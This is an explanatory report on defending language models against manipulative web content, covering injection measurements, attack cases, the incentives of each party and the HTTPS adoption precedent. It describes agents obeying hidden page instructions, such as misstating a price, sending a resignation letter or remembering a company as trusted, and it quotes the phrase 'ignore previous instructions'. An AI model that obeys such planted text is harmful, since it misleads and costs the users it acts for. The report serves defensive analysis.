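# Coordination among AI developers, website operators, policymakers and users against the manipulation of language models

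## How web content manipulates language models, and who can act against it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It can answer questions and, when a developer gives it tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment account, carry out tasks. An LLM that uses tools this way is called an agent. LLMs now search the web for their users, compare products, fill in forms and make purchases. This work requires them to read text written by strangers, some of whom want to influence the result. LLM manipulation means placing content where a model will read it in order to change the model's answers or actions against the user's interest.

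AI developers, website operators, policymakers and users can each help defend language models against manipulative web content. None of them controls the whole path from a web page to a model's action, so much of the defence depends on whether they coordinate.

### From the web page to the model

Crawlers, programs that fetch web pages in bulk, supply much of the text that developers train models on. Models also receive web text while in use. If a user asks about something recent, the system around the model runs a search, fetches a few pages and copies passages from them into the model's input. An agent opens a page, reads it, chooses an action such as a click, and repeats these steps with each new page until the task is done.

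The model rarely gets the page as a person sees it, because software converts the page first. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test collection from the AI search company Perplexity and two American universities, uses four formats: the page's HTML code, a simplified text version, the outline that browsers build for screen readers, and a screenshot. Each conversion drops some information. For *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) put up a fake council page about bin collections, with a subscription price of £52, and planted six instructions to AI assistants in it. One was a visible note, and the others included white text on a white background, text in a one-pixel element and a comment in the code. His text extractor dropped the comment and an image's description but ignored colour and size, so the other four instructions came through as ordinary text, just like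 the collection days. A person saw the £52 price, but the model also received a request, a little further down, to say that the service was free.

A model can act on such a line because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the page all reach it as a single sequence of tokens, the short chunks of text that models process. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that the model has no separate categories of "instruction" and "data". It only predicts the next token from everything so far. Developers can put markers around the page's text and train the model to discount commands inside them. This helps, but a model doesn't always do what it was trained to do.

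Older systems had a similar weakness, which engineers learned to fix. Telephone networks once carried voices and control signals on the same channel, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how a new signalling system in the 1980s moved the commands to a separate channel, so whistling no longer worked. Databases were vulnerable to SQL injection, in which a visitor types a database command into a web form. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. David C argues that nobody knows how to make the same separation inside an LLM, and that a complete fix may never come. If there were one, AI developers could ship it, and website operators, policymakers and users would have little left to do about planted commands.

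### Injection, ranking and poisoning

In indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content such as a web page, and the model obeys them as if its user had given them. For example, a bread recipe might contain a line in white text that tells AI assistants to finish every answer with a rhyme about geese. A user who asks for the baking time then gets the rhyme as well.

Ranking manipulation means writing web content so that an AI search system favours one product, site or claim over its rivals. The content does not need to include a command to the model. For example, a maker of garden hoses might publish a comparison of the ten best hoses, with its own at the top, in the tidy, quotable format that such systems seem to favour. When the model reads the page, it recommends that hose.

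Data poisoning happens earlier, in the data that developers train a model on. For example, a prankster might post on several hundred forums that the fictional village of Little Marrow holds an annual spoon-throwing festival. If a crawler collects the posts and a developer trains a model on them, the model could describe the festival to a tourist a year later without opening a web page.

These differences affect how to defend against each method. A filter can look for a command in a recipe because it is out of place there. The hose page may contain nothing odd or even false, and it is hard to distinguish manipulating a ranking from ordinary marketing. In the festival example, the model's input contains no page to inspect. Some sites also combine methods by injecting commands to climb a ranking. Most counts so far cover injection, probably because it is the easiest of the three to count.

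### How common injection is

The most detailed survey of the open web is *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, by Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". This sample contained 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They reviewed the matches by hand, singly or in groups, because many pages with such a phrase are tutorials or news stories about injection. Including results from Censys and Shodan, two search services for internet-connected machines, they confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages.

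An estimate of how common injection is must exclude the Censys and Shodan results, because the researchers found them by searching for injection phrases. Common Crawl alone yielded 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages in a million and one host in 87,000. These rates are small, although they are lower bounds because a phrase list misses unfamiliar wording and most other languages.

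The most common injection template tells the model to return random numbers. Nearly 8,900 instances try to spoil the model's output in this or a similar way, about 4,100 forbid the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 try to make a bot give itself away. Some 1,500 promote a product, a source or a job candidate, and only 13 try to steal data. (An instance can fall into more than one class.) Site operators themselves placed 80.6% of the injections in the Common Crawl part of the data. Much of this looks like a dispute between publishers and those who run the programs that copy their pages. It is debatable how much of it counts as LLM manipulation, since a line that tells a training crawler to go away does no obvious harm to a user.

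About 70% of the instances are in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as comments in the code or headers, the technical information a server sends before the page. The hidden share rises to 87% when text concealed by styling is included.

Khodayari and colleagues sampled 100 of the injections and asked 13 models to summarise the affected pages in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. Models followed the injection in 3.9% of the runs on plain text and in about 1% or less of the runs on the other formats. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models on plain text. Plain text is probably riskier because converting a page from HTML removes the markup that shows a line is invisible to people, so the injection looks like any other sentence.

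These rates need careful interpretation. On the longer formats, models often failed to produce any usable answer, in a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the runs on complete server responses, and these failures don't show that a model resisted the injection. Some injections probably never reached the model in some formats, since text extractors discard comments and headers, so the rate among injections that a model did read may be higher. The experiment also used fixed text on one task, whereas Chen and colleagues found that attackers who revise a failed injection against a particular browsing agent succeed far more often.

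Google published its own scan of Common Crawl in April 2026, using phrase matching to find candidates, its model Gemini to judge their intent and human reviewers to check the results. Google, too, found mostly pranks, search promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away, along with a few crude efforts to steal data or delete files. Attackers had not taken up the more advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025. Worryingly, the malicious category grew 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. But Google gave no underlying counts, so the rise could be from a very small base, and two points in time are weak evidence of a trend.

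Later evidence is mixed. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) checked the headers of 217 million page responses from September 2026 and found injection attempts on just 30 sites, 22 of them pranks. But *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. Reports like these are better evidence of attackers' intent than of how often attacks occur.

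All the scans of Common Crawl miss the same material, because the archive skips pages behind logins and sites that forbid crawling. Most of Facebook, LinkedIn and X is therefore missing, as are private email and shared documents. In these places, a stranger can put text in front of an agent that has access to someone's affairs. A malicious website operator can also use cloaking, which means showing an automated visitor a different page from the one a human sees, and can give the archive's crawler a clean copy. Agents that identify themselves may be easier to target this way.

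Perplexity has different evidence because it can see what its own browser agent reads. Chen and colleagues started from about 1.09 million distinct pages that automated filters had picked out over a little more than a year, to September 2026. A panel of three models found a working instruction to redirect the agent on 58,036 of them, six times as many pages as Khodayari and colleagues found in 1.2 billion URLs. The two counts are not really comparable, because Chen and colleagues relied on models to judge the pages while Khodayari and colleagues relied on people, and calculating a rate for the agent would require the total number of pages it read. Still, it would be unwise to treat Khodayari and colleagues' rate of eight in a million as the exposure of a working agent.

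GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, offers another check. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, first searched it for a list of phrases, but 116 of the 123 matches were false alarms, mostly coincidental wording or discussions of injection. They then looked for concealment instead, and found 2,281 hidden texts that address AI systems in 142.7 million posts, or 16 per million. (The 13 per million they quote for the open web appears to include the Censys and Shodan results.) Two thirds of the hidden texts were notes that projects had left for their own agents. Only 43 were attacks, about one in 3.3 million posts. More than half of the attacks targeted agents run by a project's own maintainers, and one in five named the target's actual tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently studied the project. Such targeted attacks may matter more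 than thousands of requests for random numbers.

### The four parties

AI developers choose the model, the format in which it receives a page, the tools it can use and the actions that need a person's approval. Khodayari and colleagues place the ultimate responsibility with those who build agents, and small design choices seem to matter a great deal. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 GitHub attacks, one small model carried out 19% of them, and none worked once the researchers had removed HTML comments from the input. This fits with the finding that plain text makes things worse. A converter protects the model if it deletes hidden text, but makes it more vulnerable if it keeps the text and deletes the signs that it was hidden. Filters can also flag harmless pages. Chen and colleagues report that the best general-purpose model they tried as a detector wrongly flagged about 14 to 15% of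 them. Their own small, specialised detectors did much better but still raised false alarms. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that a company cannot solve injection once and for all.

A website operator is whoever runs a site, such as a shop, publisher, forum or platform. Unlike AI developers, operators decide what their pages contain and can remove what others post there. On the evidence above, they are also the largest source of injections. Outsiders post the rest on operators' sites. In the Common Crawl data, 17.6% of instances were in material such as job advertisements that outsiders had placed on a platform, and 1.8% were in comments and similar posts. An operator may therefore be a manipulator, an unwitting host, or a publisher that uses injections because it knows no other way to keep crawlers off its work.

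Policymakers, including regulators and public security agencies, can publish guidance, back technical standards and decide who is liable when something goes wrong, though they run neither the models nor the web pages. David C's article is an example of such guidance. He advises developers to assume that injection will sometimes succeed and to limit what the system can then do, using safeguards that don't rely on an LLM. He also argues for acting early, citing the history of SQL injection. Security specialists had described it in the 1990s, but attacks didn't peak until around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches before safer defaults became normal.

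Users have the most to lose, but they often can't see the planted text because much of it is invisible on the screen. Their main control is over what an agent can access. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has advised people to give agents only the minimum access they need. How users word a request can also matter, and few would guess that asking a model to follow a site's instructions gives a stranger authority over it. In Andrews's tests, three of Anthropic's Claude models ignored instructions in a site's headers by default, but complied seven times out of nine when the user had asked them to do as the site directed.

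### The proposals in "AI Agent Traps"

In *AI Agent Traps*, a paper posted on the preprint site SSRN in March 2026, Franklin, Tomašev and three colleagues at Google DeepMind make the broadest call for these parties to act together. They define an agent trap as content engineered to misdirect or exploit a visiting agent. They sort traps by what the content acts on: the agent's perception, reasoning, memory or actions, the behaviour of many agents at once, or the person who supervises the agent. They concede that the last two categories are still largely theoretical. They argue that defence is hard because traps can look like ordinary persuasive writing, investigators struggle to trace a bad action back to the page that caused it, and attackers adapt.

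Franklin and colleagues propose that AI developers expose models to hostile examples during training and add technical defenses to running agents. A filter would assess a source before the agent reads it, a scanner would look for hidden instructions in the content, and a monitor would be able to suspend an agent that starts to behave strangely. They doubt that these defenses will be enough, so they also want standards by which websites can declare which content they intend for AI systems, reputation scores for domains based on their history of hosting malicious material, and citations that let users check where an answer came from.

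Given the measurements, these ecosystem proposals look harder to make work than they sound. A declaration is informative only if the operator is honest, and a manipulator can lie. Domain scores would work best against sites that exist to deceive, and poorly against a single bad job advertisement on a large, respectable platform. A high score for the platform would make the advertisement look trustworthy, while a low score would count against every honest employer who advertises there.

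Franklin and colleagues also ask researchers to build standard benchmarks, and companies to test agents on them before high-stakes use. Progress has been most visible on this request. *BrowseSafe++*, which appeared seven months later, pairs 38,675 manipulated pages with clean copies, though it covers injection and not the subtler traps. The main tasks for policymakers are to distinguish deliberate traps from content that an agent merely misunderstands, and to settle who is liable when a hijacked agent commits a financial crime.

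The paper mainly classifies the traps and only sketches the remedies. It proposes actions for each party, but barely discusses why a website operator would pay to protect someone else's agent, or why a developer would accept a slower, more restricted product if its competitors did not.

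## What each party gains, loses and controls

The party that could prevent a manipulation is often not the one that suffers most from it, which weakens its reasons to act.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, used a mock online shop to measure who is harmed when browsing agents read planted instructions. They put the instructions in reviews, ratings and sellers' product descriptions, and tested two agents, each running on either GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across 1,872 runs with planted content, attacks aimed at the user, such as an unwanted purchase or a leaked address, succeeded about half the time. These attacks disrupted the user's task in fewer than one run in five. Attacks aimed at other sellers succeeded slightly more often, in 57 to 60% of runs, and disrupted the task about twice as often.

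In a follow-up test, attacks that pushed a product from the category the user wanted worked in 71 to 79% of runs, against about 30% for a product from another category. The manipulations that worked best were also the hardest to notice, because a user who asked for a coffee grinder and receives one has no reason to suspect anything. Both models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may resist better. Wang and colleagues also describe harm to the platform as a by-product of nearly every attack, but this reflects their labelling, since they had tagged every attack on a user or seller with at least one platform harm in advance.

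The table splits website operators into three groups, because an honest shop, a careless forum and a site that makes its money from manipulation have little in common.

| Party | Gains from acting | Pays | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Users' trust, fewer sites that block their agents | Research, false alarms, a slower and less autonomous product | Attacks across all their users | The model, its tools and its input |
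| Honest operators | Agents that buy and quote correctly on their sites | Upkeep and moderation | Their own pages and visitors | Their own pages |
| Negligent operators | Very little | Moderation that earns nothing | What outsiders post, if they look | Posts on their platforms |
| Hostile operators | Nothing, since they profit from weak defences | Lost sales or traffic | How agents respond to their pages | The manipulative content itself |
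| Policymakers | Fewer losses among the public | Enforcement, and resistance from those who must comply | Mostly what others report | Legal duties within their borders |
| Users | Fewer bad purchases and leaks | Time and convenience | The screen and the final result | What the agent can access, and which agent they use |

### Developers and users

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) shows how much more a developer can do than anyone else. Atlas is a browser with a built-in agent, and OpenAI trained an LLM to attack that agent. The LLM proposes an injection, tests it in a simulator, reads the agent's reasoning and revises the injection. OpenAI doesn't show that reasoning to outsiders, so its LLM has better information than an outside attacker would. One attack it found was an email that made the agent send the user's chief executive a resignation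 letter when it was supposed to be drafting an out-of-office reply.

OpenAI then trained a new version of the model against such attacks and gave it to every Atlas user. It also watches for real attacks across its service, so an attack on one user can lead to protection for the rest. But OpenAI did not publish how often attacks succeeded before and after the update, so it is hard to tell how much safer Atlas became.

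Safety precautions also make the developer's product less useful. OpenAI advises people to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible, check its requests for confirmation, and give it narrow tasks. If one developer enforced this advice and a rival left it optional, customers would quickly notice that the rival's agent was faster and did more by itself, but they could not easily tell which agent better resisted prompt injection.

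Users have little power to reward safer products, even though they have the most to gain from them. They also have to decide how much access to give an AI agent before they know which pages it will read.

### Operators and policymakers

An honest operator may well want agents to visit. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a file in which a website lists what agents may do there, and distinguishes sites that sell goods or information from sites that sell attention. A shop gains when an agent completes a purchase, but a site funded by advertising can lose revenue even when an agent follows every rule, because no person sees the advertisements. Developers would have a reason to respect the file, since sites would be less likely to block their agents.

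Agents can also be expensive for platforms to serve. According to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), platforms report that an agent answering a single query may generate 20 times the traffic of a human user. This figure comes from conversations with platforms that have a stake in the issue, so it is a rough indication at best.

Honest website operators sometimes put instructions for AI systems in their pages too. Google found site authors who asked AI systems to add useful context to their summaries, which it considered benign. A publisher that tells crawlers not to reuse its articles is also open about what it wants. Like attackers, both rely on models following instructions they find in web pages, so a developer who fixes this weakness will also stop the honest operators' instructions from working.

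Negligent operators leave other people's manipulations on their sites. A small number of these operators could make a large difference by removing them. In the Common Crawl data of Khodayari and colleagues, more than a sixth of all injections were in job advertisements and similar material supplied by outsiders, and these were on just 25 hosts. Some of them are harmless checks for automated applicants, and a platform would have to pay someone to tell these apart from the other injections. The people it protected would mostly be users of other companies' agents, who pay the platform nothing.

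Hostile operators include ordinary businesses as well as criminals. Microsoft (2026) describes companies that hide instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on their sites. A visitor who clicks one gets a summary, but the hidden instructions also tell the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and found free tools for making them. Guidance won't stop a company that does this deliberately. Honest operators may need only a workable standard, and negligent ones may need some pressure, but someone has to detect hostile operators and make manipulation unprofitable for them.

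Only policymakers can force the other parties to act, but they are slow. US Senator Mark Warner released his AI AGENT Act, which concerns agents' access to platforms, as a discussion draft on June 29, 2026, when agents had already been acting inside people's browsers for more than six months. A national law also applies only within its own country, while an agent there can read pages from any other.

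### Externalities and free riding

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. Anderson and Baqer, in *Reconciling Multiple Objectives*, give an example from card payments. If a bank supplies shops with a less secure device for entering PINs, fraud rises for every bank whose customers use their cards there. The bank that chose the device is unlikely to bear more than a few percent of that fraud, so it has little reason to buy a better one.

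Agents create a similar problem. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic model of users, agent providers and platforms, represents the harm that agents impose on platforms and third parties as K = ρ₀ / (1 + ρ₁i), where i is the provider's investment, ρ₀ is the harm with no investment, and ρ₁ is how effectively investment reduces it. Suppose ρ₀ is $100, ρ₁ is 1, and each unit of investment costs $20. The first unit cuts the harm from $100 to $50, so it is worth buying for society as a whole. But if only 30% of the harm falls on the provider, through lost customers for example, the provider saves $15 for its $20 and doesn't invest. A second unit would cut the harm by only another $17, less than the unit costs, so the best outcome for society in this example still leaves $50 of harm.

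Several developers could fund a shared list of known injections. It would be cheap to start, since Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates account for 95% of the instances in their data. But if the list were public, each developer could free ride by using it without contributing, and each might wait for the others to pay.

Free riders are easy to confuse with parties that would act if enough others did but lose money by going first. A temporary push can get the latter to act, because they won't want to go back once enough of them have. Free riders prefer to hold back even after everyone else has acted, so the pressure on them has to last.

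### When adoption pays

*Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) is the standard treatment of the problem of going first. It starts from network effects, in which a technology becomes more valuable to each adopter as others adopt it. A single telephone is useless, for example, and many security standards are of little use with only one adopter.

In their model, each party pays a fixed cost c to adopt and receives a benefit B(x), where x is the share of parties that have adopted. A party adopts once B(x) exceeds c. For the benefit they use a formula based on work by Odlyzko and Tilly:

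B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), with Q = e^M − 1

M is the benefit to each adopter when everyone has adopted, and Q is set so that B(1) equals M. Because of the logarithm, each new adopter adds less benefit than the one before. Parties can see how many others have adopted, can join immediately, and lose nothing by waiting.

Take M = 2 and c = 1. If everyone adopts, each party gets a benefit of 2 for a cost of 1, so all of them come out ahead. But when only 10% have adopted, the benefit is 0.49, and joining would be a loss. The benefit reaches the cost when 1 + Qx = e^c, which gives

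x = (e^c − 1) / (e^M − 1) = 1.718 / 6.389 ≈ 0.27

The tipping point is therefore about 27%. Adoption spreads without help above that level, but below it nobody adopts, even though everyone would be better off if they all did. A subsidy that cuts c to 0.3 lowers the tipping point to 0.350 / 6.389, or just over 5%. Someone would still have to persuade the first 5%, but no longer the first 27%.

These percentages depend heavily on the shape of the benefit curve. If the benefit rose in a straight line to the same maximum, as in the older Metcalfe's law, the tipping point would be 50%, or 15% with the subsidy. Nobody has measured M or c for any standard that protects language models, so the model is useful for understanding why adoption stalls, but not for predicting when it will take off.

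Authentication, which lets a receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it, is even harder. Suppose Bob receives an unsigned email that appears to come from Alice. It may be a forgery, or Alice may not sign her mail. If Bob accepts unsigned messages, forgers can still reach him and he gains little from the system. If he rejects them, he loses contact with everyone who hasn't adopted the system.

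Ozment and Schechter draw this additional loss as shrinking while adoption grows, but they give no numbers. If this loss starts at 1 in the example above and falls in a straight line to zero, the tipping point rises from 27% to about 53%. An agent that read only signed pages would face the same difficulty, because it would miss most of the web until most sites signed their pages.

This drawback is smaller if Bob can reliably find out that Alice signs all her mail, because he can then reject unsigned messages in her name and still accept unsigned messages from other people. Ozment and Schechter hoped that DNSSEC would make this possible. DNSSEC adds signatures to the domain name system, the internet's directory of site names and addresses, so a domain could use it to publish a trustworthy statement that it always authenticates itself.

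### Six ways past the tipping point

The six remedies that Ozment and Schechter list include global and partial mandates. A global mandate penalises everyone who fails to adopt, so even the first adopter gains by complying. They reject a global mandate for DNSSEC because the US government could not impose it outside the United States. A partial mandate covers only enough parties to reach the tipping point, such as government agencies and their suppliers. It can fail to reach that point. Card companies made online merchants use encrypted connections, but most other sites did not follow at the time.

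Bundling attaches the technology to something early adopters want anyway. Adoption within a subnetwork works when one organisation can get most of the benefit alone. Companies first bought fax machines to connect their own offices, and SSH, a secure way to control a remote computer, spread because people mainly used it to reach machines in their own organisation. Coordination means a group agrees to adopt together, though somebody has to recruit the members, draft the agreement and perhaps enforce it. A subsidy lowers the cost of adoption. The US Department of Homeland Security was already paying for free DNSSEC software when Ozment and Schechter wrote.

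They expected a combination of these measures to get DNSSEC widely adopted by those who would benefit, but were unsure how quickly. This was too optimistic, as most .com names still have no DNSSEC signature two decades later. The list is a good guide to which measures can be tried, but it is little help in judging how much of each is enough.

Some parties lose even when everyone adopts. This happens when c is greater than M in the formula, and no tipping point can then make adoption worthwhile for them. A site funded by advertising may lose in this way if a standard brings it more agents and fewer human readers. The winners could in principle compensate such a site, but Ozment and Schechter point out that the gains are often spread over too many people to collect. The alternative is to force the losers to adopt, which they will resist.

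### The dispute over market failure

In *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?*, a working paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Dourado (2012) argues that the existence of an externality doesn't by itself mean that the parties will do too little if left alone, or that governments should step in. He defines a market failure as a trade that doesn't happen even though it would leave at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Nobody can observe a trade that doesn't happen, so analysts have to infer the failure, and Dourado thinks they are far too quick to do so.

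The economist Ronald Coase observed that preventing a harm has costs too, and that people can often bargain over who should bear them. Steven Cheung found, for example, that apple growers routinely paid beekeepers for pollination, though economists had cited the two as a case of benefits that nobody paid for. Where bargaining is impractical, an owner can sometimes balance the interests instead. A bar owner, for example, loses customers by choosing the wrong rule about smoking.

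Informal rules can also work. Dourado cites interviews in which security staff at internet providers described asking one another to deal with infected machines and expecting to return the favour. Providers that ignored such requests faced threats from the others. He adds that an externality may not matter to a decision about further spending. If a company already protects itself so thoroughly that extra spending would bring outsiders no further benefit, a subsidy would achieve nothing. Dourado puts the burden of proof on those who want to intervene, asking them to name worthwhile precautions that companies neglect, but he doesn't claim to have proved that there is no market failure.

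The security writer Bruce Schneier takes the other side in several blog posts collected under *Entries Tagged "externalities"*. In 2016 he discussed Sasha Romanosky's study of more than 12,000 incidents, which found that a typical one cost the company less than $200,000, or 0.4% of its annual revenue. At that price, it can make business sense to spend little on security and pay for the occasional breach. Schneier argued that governments need to act because other people often bear substantial further costs. In a 2021 essay on cloud computing, he and Trey Herr added that customers can't tell secure providers from insecure ones, so they can't reward the better ones.

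Schneier's 2016 argument is incomplete because he gives no figure for the costs to others, and a low cost to the company doesn't prove that those costs are high. The 2021 argument is stronger because it undermines Dourado's assumption that customers who value security can choose a company that provides it. Ozment and Schechter also cite a study by Saloner and Shepard, which found that larger banks adopted cash machines sooner than smaller ones. The finding suggests that network effects influence adoption, but it is weaker evidence that the market got the timing wrong.

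Dourado is right that an externality alone proves little, but his solutions look less promising for LLM manipulation. People can't bargain unless they know whom to bargain with. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces a harmful order to several joint causes: the seller's page, the search that retrieved it, the model that followed it, the agent's authority to place orders, and the review process that let the agent repeat the mistake. A user whose agent bought the right kind of product from the wrong seller may not know that anything happened, whereas an apple grower knows whose bees are in the orchard. Informal rules are also weaker against a hostile site that can come back under a new name.

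The argument about the bar owner is stronger. A large marketplace earns money from both buyers and sellers, so it has its own reasons to remove reviews that hijack agents. Dourado demands a specific precaution, and removing HTML comments from a model's input is at least one candidate. It stopped every GitHub attack that Nakibly and Babo replayed. It is unclear how many developers fail to take this precaution, or whether a law would be a sensible way to make them.

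### An adversary who adapts

Ozment and Schechter assume that a security technology never becomes less valuable to its adopters when others join. This is reasonable for many standards, but it can be false when a manipulator adapts. A filter that protects a tenth of all agents may not be worth defeating, but if it protects nine tenths, a manipulator can justify spending weeks on a way around it that will then work almost everywhere. The benefit to adopters could fall just when, in their model, adoption becomes self-sustaining, and developers would incur c again with each new attack.

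The companies that run these defences expect this kind of contest. Google notes that attackers weigh costs against benefits, that more capable agents are more valuable targets, and that automation makes attacks cheaper. OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting. *Network externalities and the deployment of security features and protocols* (Lelarge and Bolot, 2008) is somewhat closer to this situation because it models parties whose risk depends on whether others protect themselves. But the threat it models is an epidemic, such as a computer worm spreading through a network, not an opponent who studies the defence and changes tactics.

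Adaptation by manipulators can also help whoever moves first. A developer that removes hidden text protects its own users even if no other developer does, and manipulators may turn to easier targets. A defence like this doesn't depend on a tipping point in adoption. The model better fits measures that need both sides to act, such as a website declaring which content is meant for AI systems, or an agent proving its identity.

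Counting a standard's adopters can mislead. A few developers serve most users, so adoption by one of them may matter more than adoption by a hundred thousand small websites. Hostile operators can also adopt the standard. A valid signature shows who published a page but not whether its content is deceptive, and each manipulator that obtains one makes everyone else's signature a little less informative.

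## How browsers and free certificates spread encrypted web connections

In 2015, more than half of the pages people opened in Google's Chrome browser loaded without encryption. By about 2020, the share was 5% or less. Millions of website operators had to change their sites for this to happen, although much of the benefit went to their visitors.

### What HTTPS protects

A browser can fetch a page over HTTP, which sends everything as readable text, or over HTTPS, which encrypts it. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) lists three protections that HTTPS gives against an attacker on the network between the browser and the site. The attacker cannot read the traffic or alter it unnoticed, and the browser can check that it has reached the site named in the address. An observer may still learn the site's name and the size of the messages.

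A browser checks a site's identity using a certificate, a signed digital document that ties a domain name to a cryptographic key. An organisation called a certificate authority issues the certificate after confirming that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking them to place a particular file on the site. Each browser relies on a list of trusted authorities. Any authority on the list can normally issue a certificate for any domain, so a careless one endangers even sites that have never dealt with it.

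In 2006, according to Ozment and Schechter, certificates cost between $20 and almost $1,000. Fewer than 300,000 existed, compared with 40 million registered .com names, so Visa and Mastercard's mandate for online merchants had not brought HTTPS to its tipping point. Browsers also tried HTTP first unless the address began with "https". A site could redirect visitors to an encrypted page, but an attacker could interfere with the redirect, and most visitors did not notice when encryption was missing.

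The model fits HTTPS imperfectly. A shop that encrypts its pages protects its customers even if no other site does, and all the major browsers had supported HTTPS for years. The larger obstacle was the cost to each site. Network effects mattered more to browser makers, because a browser that refused unencrypted pages would have cut its users off from nearly the whole web. Browsers could become strict about encryption only after most sites had adopted it.

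### A reward and a subsidy

On August 7, 2014, Google announced in *HTTPS as a ranking signal* that its search engine would start to favour encrypted sites. Google called this a "very lightweight signal" that affected fewer than 1% of searches, and said it might strengthen it later. In the adoption model this is bundling, because encryption gives a site something it already wants, a higher search ranking, even if few other sites have adopted it. It is hard to tell how much this reward increased adoption. Felt and colleagues say only that it encourages adoption "in theory".

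Certificate prices had not fallen much by then. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that the five largest authorities charged an average of $178 in 2015 for a one-year certificate covering a single domain. The operator also had to generate a key, apply, sometimes wait for days, and install the certificate with obscure commands, which often took over an hour. Operators had to repeat this work each time a certificate expired, and they renewed about a fifth of certificates only after they had expired.

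Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority that Aas and colleagues helped build, opened to the public on December 3, 2015. A program on the website's server automatically requests a certificate, proves control of the domain, installs the certificate and renews it. The certificates are free, and they last only 90 days, so few operators would want to renew them by hand.

Aas and colleagues argue that the service had to be automated to be free, because having staff check millions of applications would have been too expensive. Automation would also have been much less useful if each certificate had required a payment. An earlier authority, StartCom, had offered free certificates for non-commercial sites since 2011 but charged for revoking them. This became a problem when a bug called Heartbleed forced many sites to revoke theirs.

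Let's Encrypt works as a cheap subsidy in the adoption model. ISRG, the nonprofit behind it, spent about $3 million in 2018, and by January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names. According to ISRG (2025), the five initial sponsors were Mozilla (the maker of Firefox), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cisco, Akamai and IdenTrust. IdenTrust, already a trusted certificate authority, vouched for Let's Encrypt's certificates so that nearly every existing browser accepted them from the start.

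Hosting companies then made the decision for many small sites at once. Squarespace and Shopify, which run websites for other businesses, built Let's Encrypt into their services. This had the effect that coordination has in the adoption model, although the sites never had to agree on anything. Mirian, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, examined a million popular sites in August 2017. They found HTTPS on 60% of the top 10,000 and 45% of the rest. Among the less popular sites, adoption was associated with low cost and with free, automatic support from the hosting company, but a site's age made little difference. These are correlations, but they fit Aas and colleagues' account.

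The US government added a partial mandate by requiring HTTPS on federal websites.

### Warnings on unencrypted pages

Browser makers started to penalise sites that had not moved to HTTPS. In early 2017, Firefox and Chrome began warning people about entering passwords or card details on HTTP pages. The table shows how Chrome's treatment of HTTP became stricter while HTTPS adoption rose. The Android figures come from different measures, so they show only the general trend.

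| Date | Chrome's response to an HTTP page | Chrome's HTTPS share on Android |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | "Not secure" label if the page asks for a password or card number | Under half of page loads |
| October 2017 | Label also appears when a user enters any data, and on every HTTP page in private browsing | 68% of traffic by early 2018 |
| July 2018 | Label on every HTTP page | 76% of traffic |
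| April 2026 | Permission request before connecting to a public HTTP site, for users with enhanced protection | Over 99% of visits to public sites in 2025 |
| October 2026 | The same request for all users by default | Not yet published |

The full warning comes close to the global mandate that Ozment and Schechter had ruled out for DNSSEC, the standard for signing domain records. A browser maker can penalize sites in every country without passing a law, but it still has to wait for adoption to rise. In a 2018 post that Paganini quotes, Google explained that HTTP use had previously been "too high" for a strong red warning on every HTTP page. When the milder label reached all HTTP pages that July, more than half of the million most popular sites were still due to receive it, according to an analysis reported by the security company Duo. But about 73% of page loads were already secure, because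 people spend much of their time on a few large sites.

Aas and colleagues tracked the certificates of 141,000 sites that stayed popular from 2015 to January 2019. Over that period, the number without encryption fell from about 62,000 to about 20,000. The largest fall, 18,400 sites, came in the eleven months after February 2017, soon after the first browser warnings. Only 330 of the tracked sites used Let's Encrypt's free certificates in January 2016, but more than 30,000 did three years later. Free certificates probably made encryption affordable, and the warnings gave operators a reason to adopt it soon. The fall slowed to 9,800 sites in the year that included the July 2018 warning. Many operators may have acted earlier, since Google had announced its plan nearly two years in advance.

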